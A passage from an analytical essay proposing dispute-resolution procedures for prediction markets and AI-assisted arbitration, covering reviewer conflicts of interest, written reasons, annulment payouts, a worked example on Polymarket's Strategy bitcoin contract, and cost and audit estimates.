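AAA arbitrators must disclose financial and personal interests throughout the case. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another. The rules don't limit how many times a party can object. That may be tolerable with two parties, but in a market with thousands of traders, someone who expected to lose could keep objecting. A platform could draw reviewers at random, exclude anyone with a related position before the panel sits, and let an independent official decide any later objection.

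The exclusion should cover contracts on the same event with other deadlines, and any shares or tokens whose price depends on the ruling. Board members need a similar rule. Kalshi's rulebook (2025) has a section on voting by interested board members, but a director with no bet still has an interest in the company that runs the market. "Scout", the dismissed UMA committee member, argued that voters without a bet don't bother to research disputes. Paying reviewers a fixed fee, whoever wins, would answer most of that objection.

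Written reasons make it easier to see whether a reviewer did the work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from deferring to it when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. An AAA award also contains reasons, but the AI drafts them. A few sentences the reviewer wrote before seeing the model's answer would be better evidence of independent thought than several polished pages.

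If the platform publishes those reasons, later reviewers and models can follow them. The AAA's procedure keeps awards confidential, so it cannot build public precedents this way. Its AI learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, so past decisions that neither party can read or challenge may influence a result.

Precedents can also preserve a poor first decision, a danger Gur-Arieh and colleagues call interpretive lock-in. A platform could let a new panel depart from a precedent if the panel explains why, and apply the change only to contracts that open afterwards. That way, traders who relied on the old reading would not lose money because of the change.

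### The power to annul

Reviewers who can answer only "yes" or "no" will have to put some questions in the wrong category. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%, roughly twice the rate they estimated for their own questions. Metaculus excludes a question from scoring as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or as "annulled" if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions failed.

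Annulment is harder when money is at stake, but Kalshi has tried an alternative to the 50–50 payout. In February 2026 it halted an Iran market after about $21.7 million in trading, and later paid traders the last price before the death of the person concerned. It then added that method to its rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The amendment also lets the Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if needed.

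Like the 50–50 payout, this method needs no extra money, but a trader holding a contract worth 10 cents receives only 10 cents. That removes most of the reward for pretending that a clear question is unclear.

The last price is easy to manipulate if traders expect an annulment. An average over several hours would be safer, provided the period ended before the event that caused the dispute.

### The Strategy contract, from start to finish

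Polymarket's contract on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May is a useful test, because the company sold in time but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. The steps below use invented votes to show how a review could have run if Polymarket had published the procedure when trading opened.

1. **Before trading.** Polymarket fixes the contract's text, the model, the roster of reviewers and the deadlines. This is its last chance to add a rule about late disclosure.
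2. **1 June.** The model finds the filing and applies both readings of the contract. The result is "yes" if the date of the sale counts and "no" if proof also had to arrive by the deadline. Because the answers differ, the case goes to people without anyone having to post a bond.
3. **2 June.** Traders have 24 hours to correct a short statement of when Strategy sold and when it disclosed the sale. They can also submit arguments about the rule.
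4. **3 June.** The platform draws three reviewers and excludes anyone who holds a Polymarket contract on Strategy, shares in the company or UMA tokens. They receive the contract as it stood when trading opened. **Polymarket's later note, which said that late confirmation did not qualify, is barred as a rule.** The company may submit it only as a dated argument from an interested party.
5. **4 June.** Each reviewer seals a provisional ruling without seeing the model's preference, the market price or the other rulings. Suppose two choose "yes" because the contract refers to when the sale occurs, as Protos reported. The third chooses "no" because nobody could have verified a sale at the deadline.
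6. **5 June.** The reviewers see one another's reasons and the model's. The third accepts that the text says nothing about the date of disclosure but still thinks a market with a deadline implies one. The panel votes 2–1 for "yes" and publishes both opinions.
7. **6 June.** Traders have 24 hours to point out an undisclosed interest, a wrong fact or a breach of the procedure. They cannot ask for a new panel merely because they prefer the other reading. If nobody finds such a fault, the market pays out.

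The whole procedure takes about as long as a UMA dispute. A different panel could have ruled "no", and the procedure would not prove that ruling wrong. Either way, traders would know who chose the interpretation and that the choice was based on the text they had traded on.

After the ruling, Polymarket could still state in every new contract whether late disclosure counts. If it noticed the problem while the May contract was open, it could list a second contract with clearer wording and leave the original unchanged. That would divide trading between the two, but no existing bet would change meaning.

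Other platforms allow more changes after a question opens. Metaculus may clarify an open question when few people have forecast on it or the change would barely affect scores. Otherwise, it may annul the question. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) amended election contracts that the exchange had already certified. Kalshi had to notify its regulator and list the affected contracts, which at least left a public record of the change. A strict limit on changes is simpler to enforce when thousands of people already hold contracts.

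### Cost, payment and audits

Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, even with help from AI. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $22. Their questions had already been filtered for clarity, so 13 minutes is a reasonable estimate for checking facts but too low for a dispute over meaning. Three reviewers who each spent two hours reading, writing reasons and discussing would cost $600.

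These figures give a rough budget for the 1,150 or so disputes that Polymarket had seen in 2026 by May. If UMA is right that about 80% of disputes concern an answer proposed too early, one person could check each of those in 13 minutes. The remaining 230 would go to panels:

(920 × 13 minutes) + (230 × 6 hours) ≈ 1,580 hours

That is less than one full-time job for a year, or about $158,000. This estimate excludes management, recruitment and legal advice, and harder cases would take longer. Even so, the cost of reviewers' time is a weak reason to leave disputed markets to a model. The disputed events that Wen and colleagues counted averaged about $1.7 million in trading, so a $600 panel would cost roughly 0.03% of that.

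Who pays for the review affects who can use it. The AAA's $2,500 fee would have been about three-quarters of the $3,266.72 that John LaPaglia claimed from Valve, and the AAA refunds it only if the other party refuses to take part. Polymarket's $750 bond is also more than many traders have at stake. A platform could pay for the cases its model escalates and charge a bond only when a trader challenges a ruling. It could also let small traders share a bond, and use part of each forfeited bond to pay the panel.

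None of this catches a wrong ruling that nobody disputes. To find those, a platform needs a random audit in which people resolve a sample of undisputed contracts without seeing the recorded result. Bosse and colleagues' check of 100 questions was an audit of this kind.

An audit of 300 contracts would take about 65 hours at 13 minutes each. If it found no errors, the platform could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its undisputed rulings were wrong. The platform should draw a separate sample from the largest markets, since a simple random sample would contain few of them. Mixing audited contracts with disputed ones would stop reviewers from assuming that every case is difficult.
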